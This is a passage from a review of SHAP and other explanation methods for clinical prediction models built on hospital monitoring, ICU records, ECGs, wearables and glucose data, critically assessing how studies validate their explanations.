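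The guideline's vocabulary is more precise for prediction than for explanation. Its glossary defines model evaluation as estimating discrimination (how well a model separates patients with and without the outcome), calibration and clinical utility, but has no entry for explanation. Caterson and colleagues finished their search ten months before the guideline appeared, so the poor reporting they found does not show that researchers ignore the guideline.

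A complete report of a SHAP analysis would have to state the estimator and its version, the background patients, whether the payoff was marginal or conditional, and whether the values are in log odds or probabilities. For a time series, it would also have to state what counted as a player and how the software filled gaps in the record. Without these details, another team could compute different SHAP values from the same model and data.

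*High-volume cervical lymph node metastasis in papillary thyroid carcinoma* (2026), a study of how thyroid cancer spreads, comes close to this standard. The researchers explained a model fitted to 521 patients. To compare two versions of the model, they used the same 150 patients as background data for both and treated the features as independent, so the values are marginal SHAP values. They reported confidence intervals for the average SHAP values and listed software versions and random seeds in the supplement.

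*Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* (Zhang, Xu and Smith, 2026) proposes three checks beyond the existing guidelines. The first is to confirm that both global and local explanations make clinical sense. The second is to repeat the SHAP analysis, for example on 1,000 bootstrap samples (random redraws of the patients) or with several random seeds, and reject the model if its leading features change rank substantially. The third is to check whether the most influential predictors have a plausible causal mechanism.

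The third check could reject useful models. Arriving by ambulance, for example, helps predict hospital admission without causing it. A predictor without a plausible mechanism is a good reason to investigate, because it may reflect an error in the data, but it does not by itself show that the predictions are wrong.

The value of the stability check depends on what the researchers repeat. *Screening Signals of Reference-Defined Metabolic Syndrome Using HbA1c and LDL Cholesterol* (2026) tested the SHAP ranking of a model's two inputs, long-term blood sugar and cholesterol, by resampling the patients. This shows whether the ranking depends on which patients' predictions the researchers explained. They would have to retrain the model each time to find out whether the ranking also depends on chance in training, as it can when inputs are near-duplicates, such as creatinine and urea.

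## Retrospective studies of hospital monitoring and patient records

In a retrospective study, researchers train a model on stored hospital records and test it on other stored records with known outcomes, so no patient's care changes. Most published explanations of predictions from hospital data that change over time come from such studies. One of the first concerned patients under general anaesthetic.

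### Low oxygen during surgery

Anaesthetists watch a patient's blood oxygen saturation on a monitor, but the monitor shows a fall only once it has begun. *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2018) describes Prescience, a system that estimates, at any moment in an operation, the risk that saturation will drop to 92% or lower within five minutes. The study used minute-by-minute records of 53,126 procedures at two hospitals.

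The model uses boosted trees, which need a fixed number of columns. The researchers therefore turned each monitor signal into moving averages and variances that give older readings less weight. In the slowest of these, a reading loses half its weight every five minutes. Together with drug doses, notes and patient details, these averages and variances gave the model 3,905 features.

To explain a prediction, they estimated Shapley values by sampling and treated all the features from one signal as a single player. They filled in missing inputs with values from 20 typical cases that summarised the whole dataset, so these are marginal SHAP values. Each explanation took less than five seconds. The software calculated in log odds and displayed the results as multipliers. In one example, a high body mass index multiplied the odds of low oxygen by 1.9, a low tidal volume (little air per breath) by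 1.4 and all minor factors together by 1.2, while a normal pulse multiplied them by 0.75. Together, these factors raised the odds to 2.4 times the usual level.

Lundberg and colleagues then replayed recorded operations to five anaesthetists, who made 198 risk estimates for the start of surgery and 523 for moments during it. Each anaesthetist used Prescience for about half the cases. The table gives the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve.

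| Task | Anaesthetists alone | Anaesthetists with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen at any time in the operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Low oxygen in the next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The anaesthetists clearly did better with help, but they always saw the predicted risk and its explanation together. An anaesthetist who ignored the explanation and copied the predicted risk would have matched Prescience's own score, which was higher than the assisted anaesthetists' score in both tasks. The predicted risk alone could therefore account for the whole improvement. The p-values for the improvement, both below 0.0001, come from resampling the test cases, so they give little indication of how other anaesthetists would perform.

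The researchers also checked the explanations against a simpler calculation, replacing one signal with values from other patients and recording how much the prediction changed. The two methods agreed closely for exhaled carbon dioxide (R² = 0.92) and for the oxygen concentration in the inhaled gas (R² = 0.81). This agreement supports the software's arithmetic but is a weaker test of the explanations, because both methods feed the model the same kind of artificial patient.

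The SHAP explanations showed that the model's pre-surgery predictions depended strongly on which of the two hospitals the patient was in. One was a major trauma centre, whose patients are more prone to low oxygen. During surgery, the hospital hardly affected the predictions, presumably because the live readings already reflected how ill the patients were.

The results on inhaled oxygen are harder to interpret. Predicted risk rose when the concentration was below 40%, and Lundberg and colleagues suggest that the common practice of keeping it near 30% may be harmful. But predicted risk also rose at high concentrations, which they attribute to possible confounding, since anaesthetists may give more oxygen to patients who are already in trouble. Confounding could just as well affect the results at low concentrations. A trial that assigned oxygen levels at random could determine whether the levels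 themselves affect risk, which more plots from the same records could not do.

*Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) reviewed anaesthesia research up to March 2026 and found that SHAP had become the dominant explanation method and that the field still lacked a standard way to evaluate explanations. New studies still use stored records. For example, *Hypoxemia prediction in pediatric patients under general anesthesia using machine learning* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2026) used them to study low oxygen in children.

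### Circulatory failure, acute illness and death

Three European systems from 2019 and 2020 applied the same idea to longer hospital stays. One of them, the Swiss system circEWS, predicts circulatory failure within the next eight hours. Hyland and colleagues developed it on 36,098 intensive care admissions. Like Prescience, it applies boosted trees to a table of features computed from the time series.

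The researchers tested their SHAP ranking more thoroughly than most teams by removing each of the 20 highest-ranked variables in turn and measuring the model's accuracy again. Only removing lactate made a noticeable difference. Without it, the area under the precision-recall curve was 41.1%, compared with 46.7% for the full model and 45.4% for the compact one. Removing mean arterial pressure, which ranked second, had little effect, probably because systolic and diastolic pressure were also among the inputs. A high SHAP rank therefore showed that the model used a variable, but not that its accuracy depended on that variable.

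Parts of the ranking were also unstable. Lactate came first in all five splits of the data, but the rank of a blood-clotting test, twelfth in the published table, had a standard deviation of 34.6 places. The most important feature from that test was how often staff had measured it, not its result. Doctors' concern about bleeding or liver function might explain this, but the SHAP value cannot show why they ordered the test.

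Lauritsen, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable artificial intelligence model to predict acute critical illness*, used a convolutional network that takes the sequence of measurements directly as input. For each patient, it received 24 hourly values of six vital signs and 28 laboratory tests. The data covered 163,050 admissions of 66,288 residents of four Danish municipalities. Separate models predicted sepsis (organ failure caused by infection), acute kidney injury and acute lung injury at times ranging from 24 hours before onset to onset itself.

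For sepsis, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve was 0.92 at onset and 0.80 a day earlier. The area under the precision-recall curve fell much more sharply, from 0.43 to 0.08. Sepsis occurred in 2.44% of admissions, so most alarms raised a day ahead would be false.

The explanations came from deep Taylor decomposition, not SHAP. This method starts with the network's output, calls it relevance, and passes it back layer by layer. Each neuron divides its relevance $R$ among the neurons that feed it, and neuron $i$ receives the share

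$$r_i=R\cdot\frac{a_i\max(w_i,0)}{\sum_k a_k\max(w_k,0)}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight of its connection to the neuron that passes relevance back. For example, if a neuron has a relevance of 0.6 and two others contribute 2 and 1 to it, they receive 0.4 and 0.2. The formula treats negative weights as zero, so the method traces evidence for the illness and largely ignores evidence against it. The relevance starts from the prediction, so patients with a low predicted risk have low scores throughout, whereas SHAP starts from the difference between the prediction and an average.

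Lauritsen and colleagues checked the quality of the explanations only by having specialists in emergency medicine inspect them. The team did not alter the inputs to test whether the network depended on the measurements with high relevance.

The third system combined a recurrent network with SHAP. In *Dynamic and explainable machine learning prediction of mortality* (2020), Thorsen-Meyer, Nielsen and colleagues trained the network on 14,190 admissions to four Danish intensive care units. Every hour, the network updated its estimate of each patient's risk of dying within 90 days; 33.1% of the patients died in that period. The network used 44 features drawn from SAPS III, an established severity score that doctors calculate at admission.

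The predictions improved as data accumulated, with the area under the curve rising from 0.73 at admission to 0.82 after 24 hours, 0.85 after 72 hours and 0.88 at discharge. At a fifth hospital, with 5,827 patients, it rose from 0.75 at admission to 0.83 at discharge. SHAP gave each feature's contribution at any point in the stay, and the researchers compared these contributions with the variables in the original score. They argue that such explanations let a clinician judge whether something in a patient's condition or care is "potentially actionable", a reasonable hypothesis that a study of stored records cannot test.

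Researchers have since applied similar methods outside intensive care. In *Development and validation of a dynamic prediction model for unplanned ICU admission*, Placido, Thorsen-Meyer and colleagues (2022) predicted which hospital patients would die or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care.

### One patient over 24 hours

Lauritsen and colleagues show the full timeline for a patient whom the network gave a 76.2% risk of sepsis. Each of the ten most relevant measurements has a row covering the 24 hours before the prediction. Each reading is a dot, coloured by whether the value was high or low and sized by its relevance.

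The top rows are respiratory rate, pulse and albumin, a blood protein. The patient's breathing and pulse were fast, and albumin was low. The dots for respiratory rate and pulse grow larger over the day because the network gave more weight to recent values. The readings themselves do not seem to rise as the prediction approaches, so a nurse would be wrong to take the larger dots as a sign that breathing was getting worse.

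Timelines from Prescience and circEWS look similar, but they explain a series of predictions, and the horizontal axis shows when the model made each one. The sepsis timeline explains a single prediction, and its axis shows when staff took each measurement. For one patient in the Prescience example, the predicted risk of low oxygen saturation jumped at the end of an hour of surgery. The contribution of tidal volume had grown because the patient's breaths had become smaller, and oxygen saturation then fell to 92% or lower.

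Hyland and colleagues similarly followed one feature over several hours. It measured how closely the patient's lactate curve from four hours earlier matched a short characteristic pattern. Its SHAP value rose 5.5 hours before the circulation failed. Just before the failure, the match became even closer and raised the score again. A doctor could learn from this that the shape of the lactate curve was raising the score, but would need the raw results to see which blood sample was responsible.

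A model that receives only summaries can still produce explanations that change over time, because the summaries change. *Explainable machine learning for predicting ICU mortality in myocardial infarction patients* calls its data "pseudo-dynamic" and uses tabular models to explain the risk of death after a heart attack over time. However, such a model cannot assign credit to individual readings that the summary has merged. In Prescience's five-minute average, a reading from ten minutes ago has a quarter of the weight of the latest one, and the SHAP value for tidal volume covers all these readings together.

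### Recent sepsis models

The review by Mazza and colleagues found that explanations are now routine in sepsis research, but most of them describe tree models. In 2024, *An Overview of Explainable AI Studies in the Prediction of Sepsis Onset*, by Nicolaou, Stylianides and colleagues, examined eight studies of sepsis onset and five of death from sepsis. Nine of the 13 used SHAP, and models that combine many decision trees, such as random forests, were usually the most accurate. Of the three onset studies that used only deep learning, one used SHAP together with a gradient-based heat map, one used other heat maps, and one used sensitivity analysis, which measures how the output responds to each input.

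*Intelligent Prediction Platform for Sepsis Risk Based on Real-Time Dynamic Temporal Features* (2025) is typical of the studies that use tree models, despite its title. The researchers used data from 1,118 intensive care patients in a public US database, 550 of whom had sepsis. From three hours of monitoring, they calculated the mean, standard deviation and last value of each of eight measurements, including blood pressure, temperature and blood sugar. They trained AdaBoost, an older form of boosting, on these 24 numbers, and it reached an area under the curve of 0.76 in 224 test patients. They used TreeSHAP to explain the model's predictions.

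The paper explains one patient's prediction in detail. Variation in systolic blood pressure raised the predicted risk most, and the researchers report that the results "basically align with clinical intuition". But the explanation lists a last systolic pressure of 15 and a last diastolic pressure of 75, an impossible combination. It also shows the systolic value of 15 as lowering the risk of sepsis, although the paper's summary plot links low systolic pressure to higher risk. A recording or display error may be to blame, but the researchers did not catch the problem when they judged that the explanation made clinical sense.

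The same study has a less visible problem. The researchers list several methods for filling gaps in the data, including using the average of the patient's own group, with or without sepsis. A missing temperature in a patient with sepsis would then take the average temperature of sepsis patients, which gives the model a clue to the diagnosis that nobody would have in advance at the bedside. A SHAP plot would not reveal this, because it would show only that temperature was important, as any doctor would expect.

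Some teams use sequence models without attribution. Gupta, Chauhan and colleagues (2024) trained a long short-term memory network on records from 40,336 patients to predict sepsis six hours ahead, in *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI*. The network reads four hours of data at a time, with 21 values per hour, and raises an alert after three warnings within five hours. The median alert came four hours before onset.

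Gupta and colleagues say that clinicians need explanations, but that the results of SHAP, Integrated Gradients and LIME are difficult to interpret for complex time series with many variables. They instead offer a graph of the patient's hourly sepsis risk, which shows when the risk rose but not which measurements raised it. In a test set where half the patients had sepsis, only 3.18% of alerts were false, but about 30% were false in a more realistic set where about 7% had it.

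### Patients on ventilators

*Explainable deep-learning models to predict diaphragmatic dysfunction and cognitive stress* (Wang, Bai and Jin, 2026) comes closer to the methods designed for sequences. It used records of ventilated patients from eight hospitals to predict delirium and weakness of the diaphragm (the main breathing muscle), both complications of ventilation. A long short-term memory network processed vital signs, ventilator settings and drug doses in five-minute steps, and a second network processed ultrasound videos of the diaphragm, available for 4,783 patients.

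The combined model had an area under the curve of 0.902 for diaphragm weakness, compared with 0.811 for the clinical data alone and 0.749 for the videos alone. Wang and colleagues computed Deep SHAP values and summed them within sliding time windows. This is simpler than WindowSHAP, which calculates a Shapley value for each window as a unit. The researchers report overall rankings of the predictors, not the timelines their method was meant to produce.

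The top predictor of diaphragm weakness was the thickening fraction, which measures how much the muscle thickens as the patient breathes in. But the study defines weakness as a thickening fraction below 20% or a movement of less than 10 mm. The ultrasound results that define the outcome and the videos given to the model both come from shortly before the decision to stop ventilation, possibly from the same examination, so the model may be measuring weakness more than predicting it. The delirium results have a similar flaw, because the sedation score near the top of the ranking is also part of one definition of the outcome.

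Movement of the diaphragm also ranked high for delirium, which the researchers see as support for a "lung–brain axis", a biological link between breathing and brain function. However, severe illness and heavy sedation could affect both the diaphragm and the brain without any such link. It is also unclear whether the ultrasound helped to predict delirium, since the reported area under the curve is 0.792 for both the combined model and the version without ultrasound. The number of patients is uncertain too, with 25,751 in the abstract and 21,648 after all exclusions in the methods.

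The table separates the models that read a sequence from those that receive summaries.

| Study | Input | Model | Attribution method | How the researchers checked the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lundberg and colleagues | Summaries of each signal | Boosted trees | Sampled Shapley values | Replaced one signal at a time |
| Hyland and colleagues | Summaries of each variable | Boosted trees | SHAP | Removed leading variables one at a time |
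| *Intelligent Prediction Platform for Sepsis Risk Based on Real-Time Dynamic Temporal Features* | Summaries of three hours | AdaBoost | TreeSHAP | Compared with clinical knowledge |
| Lauritsen and colleagues | Hourly sequence | Convolutional network | Deep Taylor decomposition | Doctors inspected them |
| Thorsen-Meyer and colleagues | Hourly sequence | Recurrent network | SHAP | Compared with an existing score |
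| Wang and colleagues | Five-minute sequence and video | Recurrent and video networks | Deep SHAP | Compared with clinical knowledge |
| Gupta and colleagues | Hourly sequence | Recurrent network | None | Not applicable |

The two teams that checked their explanations by altering the data both used tree-based models. The researchers who used sequence models relied on whether the explanations looked right, even though attribution methods are less exact for these models and the need for checks is greater.

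### Sequences of visits and whole patient records

Outside hospital wards, a patient's record may consist of visits months apart, each with a list of diagnoses, drugs and test results. Few attribution studies examine such sequences, but the work on DynSHAP analyses patients with liver disease and a dataset on multiple sclerosis.

Even less evidence exists on transformers that read a person's whole record, in which each diagnosis, prescription or procedure is one item in a long sequence. Yeo and colleagues included transformers in their tests, but these read 48 hours of intensive care data, not years of medical history. Results from such short records may not apply to whole records, because the two kinds of data differ in ways that affect the SHAP calculation.

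Repeated codes in patient records split credit even more finely than neighbouring hourly readings do. The code for diabetes may appear at 20 visits if a patient has had the disease for years. If a single mention is enough to raise the predicted risk of kidney failure by 10 points, each of the 20 gets half a point. An analyst can avoid this by treating all mentions of a disease as one feature, but then loses the date of the diagnosis.

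Missing items also differ in meaning. If a blood pressure reading is missing, the software can substitute a plausible value from another patient. A missing diagnosis code could mean that the patient was healthy, that nobody looked, or that care took place elsewhere. If the software deletes the code instead, the sequence becomes shorter and the visit may no longer make sense, for example when an insulin prescription remains but the diabetes code is gone.

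### What stored records can show

A retrospective study can show which associations a model has learned and how accurate its predictions are for patients it has not seen. With SHAP, it can also show how the contributions of the model's inputs differ between patients or during a hospital stay. Sometimes this exposes a fault in the data, such as the difference between the two hospitals in the Prescience study.

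Hospital data reflect doctors' actions. Lundberg and colleagues stress that their model predicts low oxygen under usual care, not what would happen if the anaesthetist did nothing. A patient can have a low predicted risk because anaesthetists normally step in. Hyland and colleagues face the same problem when they count false alarms, because an alarm that circEWS would have raised counts as false if a doctor's treatment then prevented circulatory failure.

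Treatment can even make a dangerous finding look unimportant in a SHAP explanation. Suppose that 100 patients have a warning sign and that 40% of such patients deteriorate without treatment. Doctors notice the sign in 90 of them, and treatment prevents three quarters of the expected cases, so 9 of the 90 deteriorate instead of 36. Of the 10 untreated patients, 4 deteriorate, which brings the recorded risk to 13%. If the average patient's risk is also 13%, the sign has a SHAP value of zero in a model that uses it as the only input. That value is correct for the model, but the risk would rise to 40% if the hospital stopped responding to the sign.

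Computing an explanation also does not show that it is faithful. Researchers can test faithfulness on stored data, but most of these studies did not. Stored data cannot show whether the explanations benefit patients, because no clinician acted on them. Even in the Prescience study, the five anaesthetists estimated risks for operations that were already over.

### Does a familiar list of risk factors validate a model?

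Many of these papers defend a model by pointing out that its most important features are ones doctors already know. Nicolaou and colleagues note that most of the leading features in their 13 studies match the measurements in existing severity scores. Such a match is good evidence for a model only if a flawed model would be unlikely to produce it. A model that ranked the day of the week above blood pressure would still deserve suspicion.

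The choice of inputs often guarantees that a SHAP ranking will contain familiar predictors. Doctors selected the 34 measurements for the Danish warning system and preferred those with known links to acute illness. Thorsen-Meyer and colleagues took their features from an existing score. In the 2025 sepsis study, all 24 features came from eight standard measurements, so any ranking of them would have looked familiar.

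Definitions can have the same effect, as with lactate in circEWS and creatinine in the kidney model of Lauritsen and colleagues. A sepsis model from one study in the overview by Nicolaou and colleagues had an area under the curve of 0.98, and its leading features included antibiotics. A common definition of sepsis requires suspected infection, which researchers identify in the records partly from antibiotic prescriptions. Such a model may be detecting that doctors already suspect sepsis.

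Clinical knowledge can also explain opposite results. For the Danish patient with a 76.2% risk, fast breathing was the leading sign of sepsis. For the patient in the 2025 study, a low average breathing rate raised the predicted risk, and the researchers described this too as consistent with the disease. Both could be right, since patients differ, but if either result would have counted as confirmation, agreement with clinical knowledge is a weak test. Bar charts of average absolute SHAP values provide an even weaker test because they leave out the direction of the effect. A model in which high lactate lowered the predicted risk could have the same chart as one in which it raised the risk.

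A model with a sensible ranking can also perform poorly in some patients. At the chosen alarm threshold, circEWS caught 76.6% of failures in neurological patients, compared with 91.2% in the others. In neurosurgical patients, only 8.1% of its alarms were correct, compared with 30.0% in the rest. Hyland and colleagues suspect that the definition of the outcome is the cause. Brain injury can raise lactate by itself, and doctors often use drugs to keep these patients' blood pressure high, so a patient can meet the definition without being in shock. A doctor would find it reasonable that lactate ranks at the top, and could not detect this problem from the ranking.

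A familiar list of features adds little evidence that a model is sound. Suppose that 95% of sound models and 90% of flawed ones produce such a list, and that a given model is as likely to be sound as flawed. A familiar list then raises the chance that the model is sound from 50% to about 51%, while an unfamiliar list lowers it to 33%. These percentages are invented, but an unfamiliar list changes the estimate more than a familiar one whenever most flawed models also produce familiar lists. Surprising features are therefore more worth reporting than expected ones, even though some will turn out to be real discoveries.

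Comparing a model's risk factors with doctors' judgement is more informative if the doctors give theirs first. Lundberg and colleagues asked four anaesthetists to list the most important risk factors before they used Prescience, then compared the lists with the model's rankings. Agreement was good overall, but lung disease and asthma, which the doctors ranked second and fourth for the start of surgery, were not important in the model. The hospitals' records had captured both conditions poorly. An anaesthetist who knows this can allow for a patient's asthma when reading the predicted risk, but a list of the model's top features alone would not have included asthma.

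## Studies of ECGs, wearables and other continuous signals

A heart rate of 130 is fast at any hour of a hospital stay, so its SHAP value is fairly easy to interpret. A single sample of an electrocardiogram (ECG) is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on where it falls in the heartbeat. An ECG records the heart's voltage at least a hundred times a second, and doctors read the shapes and intervals in the recording. The P wave appears when the atria activate, the QRS complex when the ventricles activate, and the T wave as the ventricles recover. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows a heartbeat in which two samples have exactly the same height but belong to different parts of the beat.

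The 137th sample of an ECG may fall on the QRS complex in one patient and on the flat line between beats in another, so averaging its SHAP values over many patients mixes unrelated parts of the heartbeat.

The channels also contain overlapping information. A standard ECG has 12 leads, and lead III always equals lead II minus lead I. If the software replaces lead I but keeps leads II and III, it creates a recording that no set of electrodes could produce.

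Researchers have tried three main kinds of player for ECGs: raw samples, segments of the heartbeat, and named measurements such as voltages and intervals.

### Raw samples and counterfactuals

In *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations*, Mozolewski, Bayrak and colleagues (2025) started from raw ECG samples. They trained a network with convolutional and recurrent layers on PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 ECGs. The network assigns each ECG one or more of five labels: normal, heart attack, ST or T wave changes, conduction disturbance and hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle). Each ten-second recording has 1,000 time points in each of 12 leads, so there are 12,000 players. The researchers estimated the players' SHAP values with GradientSHAP.

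With so many inputs, SHAP spreads credit even more thinly than it does among hourly readings. GradientSHAP's intermediate points are also unrealistic for ECGs. If the beats in two recordings do not line up, the signal halfway between them contains both sets of beats at half height.

Mozolewski and colleagues turned the SHAP values into something easier to look at, a counterfactual. This is an altered version of the patient's ECG that the network classifies differently. Their method has four steps:

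1. Keep the 10% of SHAP values that are largest in absolute size, and find how far those samples can vary without changing the prediction.
2. Use these ranges to help group the recordings in each class, and choose a typical real recording from each group as a prototype. This gave 27 prototypes.
3. Stretch or compress the prototype closest to the patient's ECG until its beats line up with the patient's.
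4. Copy parts of the prototype into the patient's ECG, looking for the smallest set of changes that produces the new label.

They compared three versions on 963 test recordings.

| Version | Share of the signal changed | Network gave the intended label |
|---|---|---|
| Whole prototype | 98.4% | 100% |
| Parts of the prototype, beats not aligned | 79.6% | 100% |
| Parts of the prototype, beats aligned | 78.0% | 81.3% |

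The first row shows 100% because the researchers accepted only prototypes that the network already classified correctly. The aligned version looks most like a real ECG of the same patient, but it still changes more than three quarters of the signal, so it tells a cardiologist little about which part mattered. Its success rate ranged from 98.9% when the target was a heart attack to 13.2% when it was hypertrophy. Only 23 recordings with hypertrophy had passed the selection for prototypes.

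SHAP has a smaller role in the result than the method's description suggests. The software selects the parts to copy by the voltage difference between the two recordings, with double weight near the peak of each QRS complex. The reported 43% gain in "temporal stability" comes from a measure that only compares a counterfactual with a slightly shifted copy of itself, so it does not involve the network.

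Three clinicians who reviewed the plots preferred a single counterfactual with the important parts highlighted. They were concerned when a counterfactual that changed a normal ECG to one showing a heart attack altered chest leads that did not match the known location of the damage. Sometimes an unexpected highlight drew their attention to a subtle feature they might have missed.

Another way to simplify sample-level values is to sum them by lead. *Explainable Parallel CNN-LSTM Model for Differentiating Ventricular Tachycardia from Supraventricular Tachycardia* (2025) does this for a network that distinguishes two fast heart rhythms. Lead V6 stood out, and the paper recommends prioritising it in ECG monitoring. This recommendation goes beyond the evidence because, as with creatinine and urea, a retrained network might rely on the neighbouring lead V5 instead. The lead a network relies on is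 also not necessarily the best one for a doctor to watch.

### Segments of the heartbeat

When SHAP assigns credit to segments of a signal, the units it scores are closer to what a cardiologist sees. In *Wearable Single-Lead ECG Detects Fine-Grained Structural Heart Disease Through Echo-Report Supervision*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 37,389 pairs of ECGs and heart ultrasound reports. The network screens for 13 structural problems, such as weak pumping or a narrowed valve, using one lead. For weak pumping, the area under the curve was 0.924 in the first hospital and 0.866 in 16,621 recordings from another. For an enlarged left atrium, it was only 0.665 and 0.610.

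To explain a prediction, He and colleagues divided each beat into six segments at fixed distances from the QRS peak. They set one segment to zero in every beat of the recording and measured how far the predicted probability fell per second of masked signal. They call the results Shapley values, but the method removes only one segment at a time and never tests combinations of segments (coalitions). The results can therefore differ greatly from Shapley values when two segments carry the same evidence. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 80% when the input contains an abnormal QRS complex, an abnormal T wave or both, and 10% when it contains neither. If both are present, masking either one alone leaves the prediction at 80%, so both score zero, although their Shapley values would be 35 percentage points each.

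The fixed distances also cause a problem in some conduction disorders, where the QRS complex lasts longer than its 100-millisecond window. The method would then assign part of the complex to the ST segment.

He and colleagues explained only the five patients with the highest predicted probability for each condition. The scores often matched medical knowledge. For fluid around the heart, the QRS complex scored highest, and it was also smaller in high-risk patients. The paper concludes that the network's insights are "mechanistically valid", but five selected patients per condition cannot establish that. The paper also says the predictions accurately tracked ultrasound measurements, but the predicted probability of weak pumping correlated only weakly (−0.22) with the measured pumping fraction.

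GRAIL, by Menadjiev and colleagues, computes true Shapley-type values for segments of a heartbeat. The players are the P wave, QRS complex and T wave, each described by a few features such as its level and peak. When a feature is missing, a statistical model generates a new version of that segment that fits the rest of the beat. GRAIL divides credit using Owen values, a two-level form of the Shapley value that keeps the features of one segment together. Age and sex can also be players, with their contributions measured on the same scale as those of the signal.

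Menadjiev and colleagues tested whether each method's scores matched the change in the network's output when they removed a segment. On 100 ECGs, GRAIL's rank correlation was 0.828, compared with 0.662 for KernelSHAP, the best of the 12 other methods. They filled in the removed segments with the same generator that GRAIL uses for its explanations, which gives GRAIL an advantage. When they used a cruder replacement, GRAIL's correlation fell to 0.374, and eight of the 12 other methods did better. They argue that GRAIL still performs well in this second test, but they compare it with only two of the other methods to support that claim.

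In 40 explanations from a network that detects hypertrophy, age had a larger average contribution than the QRS complex (1.66 versus 1.43 in log odds) and ranked first in 62.5% of cases. Cardiologists diagnose hypertrophy on an ECG largely from the height of the QRS complex. An explanation limited to the waveform would not have shown how much the network relied on age.

Clinical knowledge can justify opposite results, as with breathing rate in sepsis. The GRAIL paper says in one place that the network found hypertrophy in an example heartbeat, and in another that the network correctly found none in the same heartbeat, giving a clinical reason each time.

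### Named measurements

ECG machines automatically measure voltages, durations and areas. A model trained on these measurements takes a table as input, so researchers can use boosted trees and TreeSHAP.

*Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features* (Zhou, Luo and Du, 2026) compared three programs' measurements of the same 11,692 ECGs, of which 2,258 showed hypertrophy and the rest were normal. Extreme gradient boosting was the most accurate of four types of model with each program's measurements.

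| Measuring program | Measurements | Area under the curve | Highest SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE 12SL | 782 | 0.986 | T wave duration in V6, ST level in V6, age |
| Glasgow Uni-G | 702 | 0.985 | T wave height in V6, T wave area in V6, T wave height in V5 |
| ECGDeli | 529 | 0.983 | T wave height in aVR, R wave height in V5, R wave height in V1 |

The three models are almost equally accurate, but their explanations differ. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the T wave in lead aVR captures something that the two commercial programs do not measure separately. However, aVR records the heart from roughly the opposite side to V5 and V6, so it may show much of the same change upside down. A doctor who saw only one of these rankings could attribute to hypertrophy a result that comes from the software.

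The high accuracy calls for similar caution. Cardiologists labelled the ECGs by reading them, and no ultrasound or magnetic resonance scan confirmed that the heart muscle was thick. The models therefore learned to reproduce those readings, and a high SHAP value for the T wave may reflect what cardiologists look for. The task was also easier than in practice, because the researchers left out patients whose ECGs showed only other abnormalities. They retrained the models on all the data before computing SHAP values, so the explanations describe slightly different models from the ones they had tested.

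A named measurement may still mean little to a doctor. *A Multimodal and Explainable Machine Learning Approach to Diagnosing Multi-Class Ejection Fraction* (2026) combines ECG summaries with patient records to estimate how well the heart pumps. One influential input is spectral entropy, which measures how irregular a signal's mix of frequencies is. Few clinicians would recognise it on a tracing. Another is a past diagnosis of heart muscle disease, so for patients with that diagnosis, part of the prediction repeats what doctors already know.

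*Detecting low left ventricular ejection fraction from ECG* (2026) uses predicted ECG diagnoses as the inputs that SHAP scores. TreeSHAP can then show, for example, that a probable conduction disorder raised the predicted risk of weak pumping. This is easy to read, but it explains only the last step, so the doctor still cannot see why the software suspected the disorder.

Age appears again in *Explainable and externally validated machine learning for neurocognitive diagnosis via electrocardiograms* (2025), which predicts neurological and psychiatric conditions from ECG intervals and patient details. Age had the highest SHAP values for every condition. For dementia and delirium, the leading ECG feature was a short interval between beats, which means a fast heart rate. Many illnesses speed up the heart, so this is weak evidence of a specific link between the ECG and the brain.

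Named measurements are the easiest of the three kinds of player to check against a tracing, but they work only for models that use them as inputs. Segments are the better compromise for a network that takes the waveform itself as input, as long as the software finds their boundaries correctly in each patient.

### Wearables and wrist sensors

Early studies of wearables also often used SHAP. Abdelaal, Aupetit and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Applications of Explainability in Wearable Data Analytics*, reviewed 25 studies published from 2018 to 2022, most of which used data collected in everyday life. Twelve used SHAP. Five tested their explanations with users, over periods ranging from about four minutes to six months. The participants were healthy volunteers or people with raised blood pressure, and none of the studies tested explanations with clinicians. Some of these tests did not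 concern attribution; one, for example, compared two ways of wording a daily step goal.

Shaik, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent Deep Learning in Medicine*, applied Shapley values to two deep networks, one of them a recurrent network with attention. They used the networks to predict heart rate from the public PPG-DaLiA dataset and to recognise physical activities from another, MHEALTH. To save time, they estimated the Shapley values from random samples. They propose the framework for psychiatry and mental health, but neither task involves a psychiatric outcome.

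A single Shapley value per input feature is hard to interpret for wrist sensors. These devices estimate the pulse by shining light into the skin, and movement disturbs the signal. Most also measure movement. In a heart rate model, a high Shapley value for movement could mean either that the model has learned that exercise speeds up the heart or that it is using the movement data to correct a noisy pulse signal.

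The main limitation of the work by He and colleagues is also a lack of noisy data. Its title includes the word "wearable", but all the recordings came from hospital ECG machines. They acknowledge that these recordings lack the movement artefacts of consumer devices, so the accuracy and the explanations may not carry over to a watch.

### Continuous glucose monitoring

A continuous glucose monitor measures sugar levels under the skin every few minutes. Three of the 25 studies that Abdelaal and colleagues reviewed used one. Two combined it with a wristband to predict low or high blood sugar up to 60 minutes ahead. The third studied the timing of people's meals and used a SHAP bubble plot to explain their glucose levels. These studies predate 2023 and provide little evidence about current glucose models.

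In glucose forecasting, the choice of player can mislead a patient. Suppose a model forecasts glucose in 30 minutes by adding twice the change over the past 15 minutes to the latest reading. If a patient's glucose has fallen from 6 to 5 mmol/L over those 15 minutes, the forecast is 3 mmol/L, which is dangerously low. The background average is 8 mmol/L for both readings.

| Players | Contributions to the forecast |
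|---|---|
| The two raw readings | Latest reading −9, earlier reading +4 |
| Level and trend | Current level −3, recent fall −2 |

Both rows correctly explain the drop of 5 from the average forecast of 8. In the first row, the earlier reading seems to raise glucose, although it matters only because it shows that glucose is falling. The patient can see what is wrong from the second row.

### Gait and EEG

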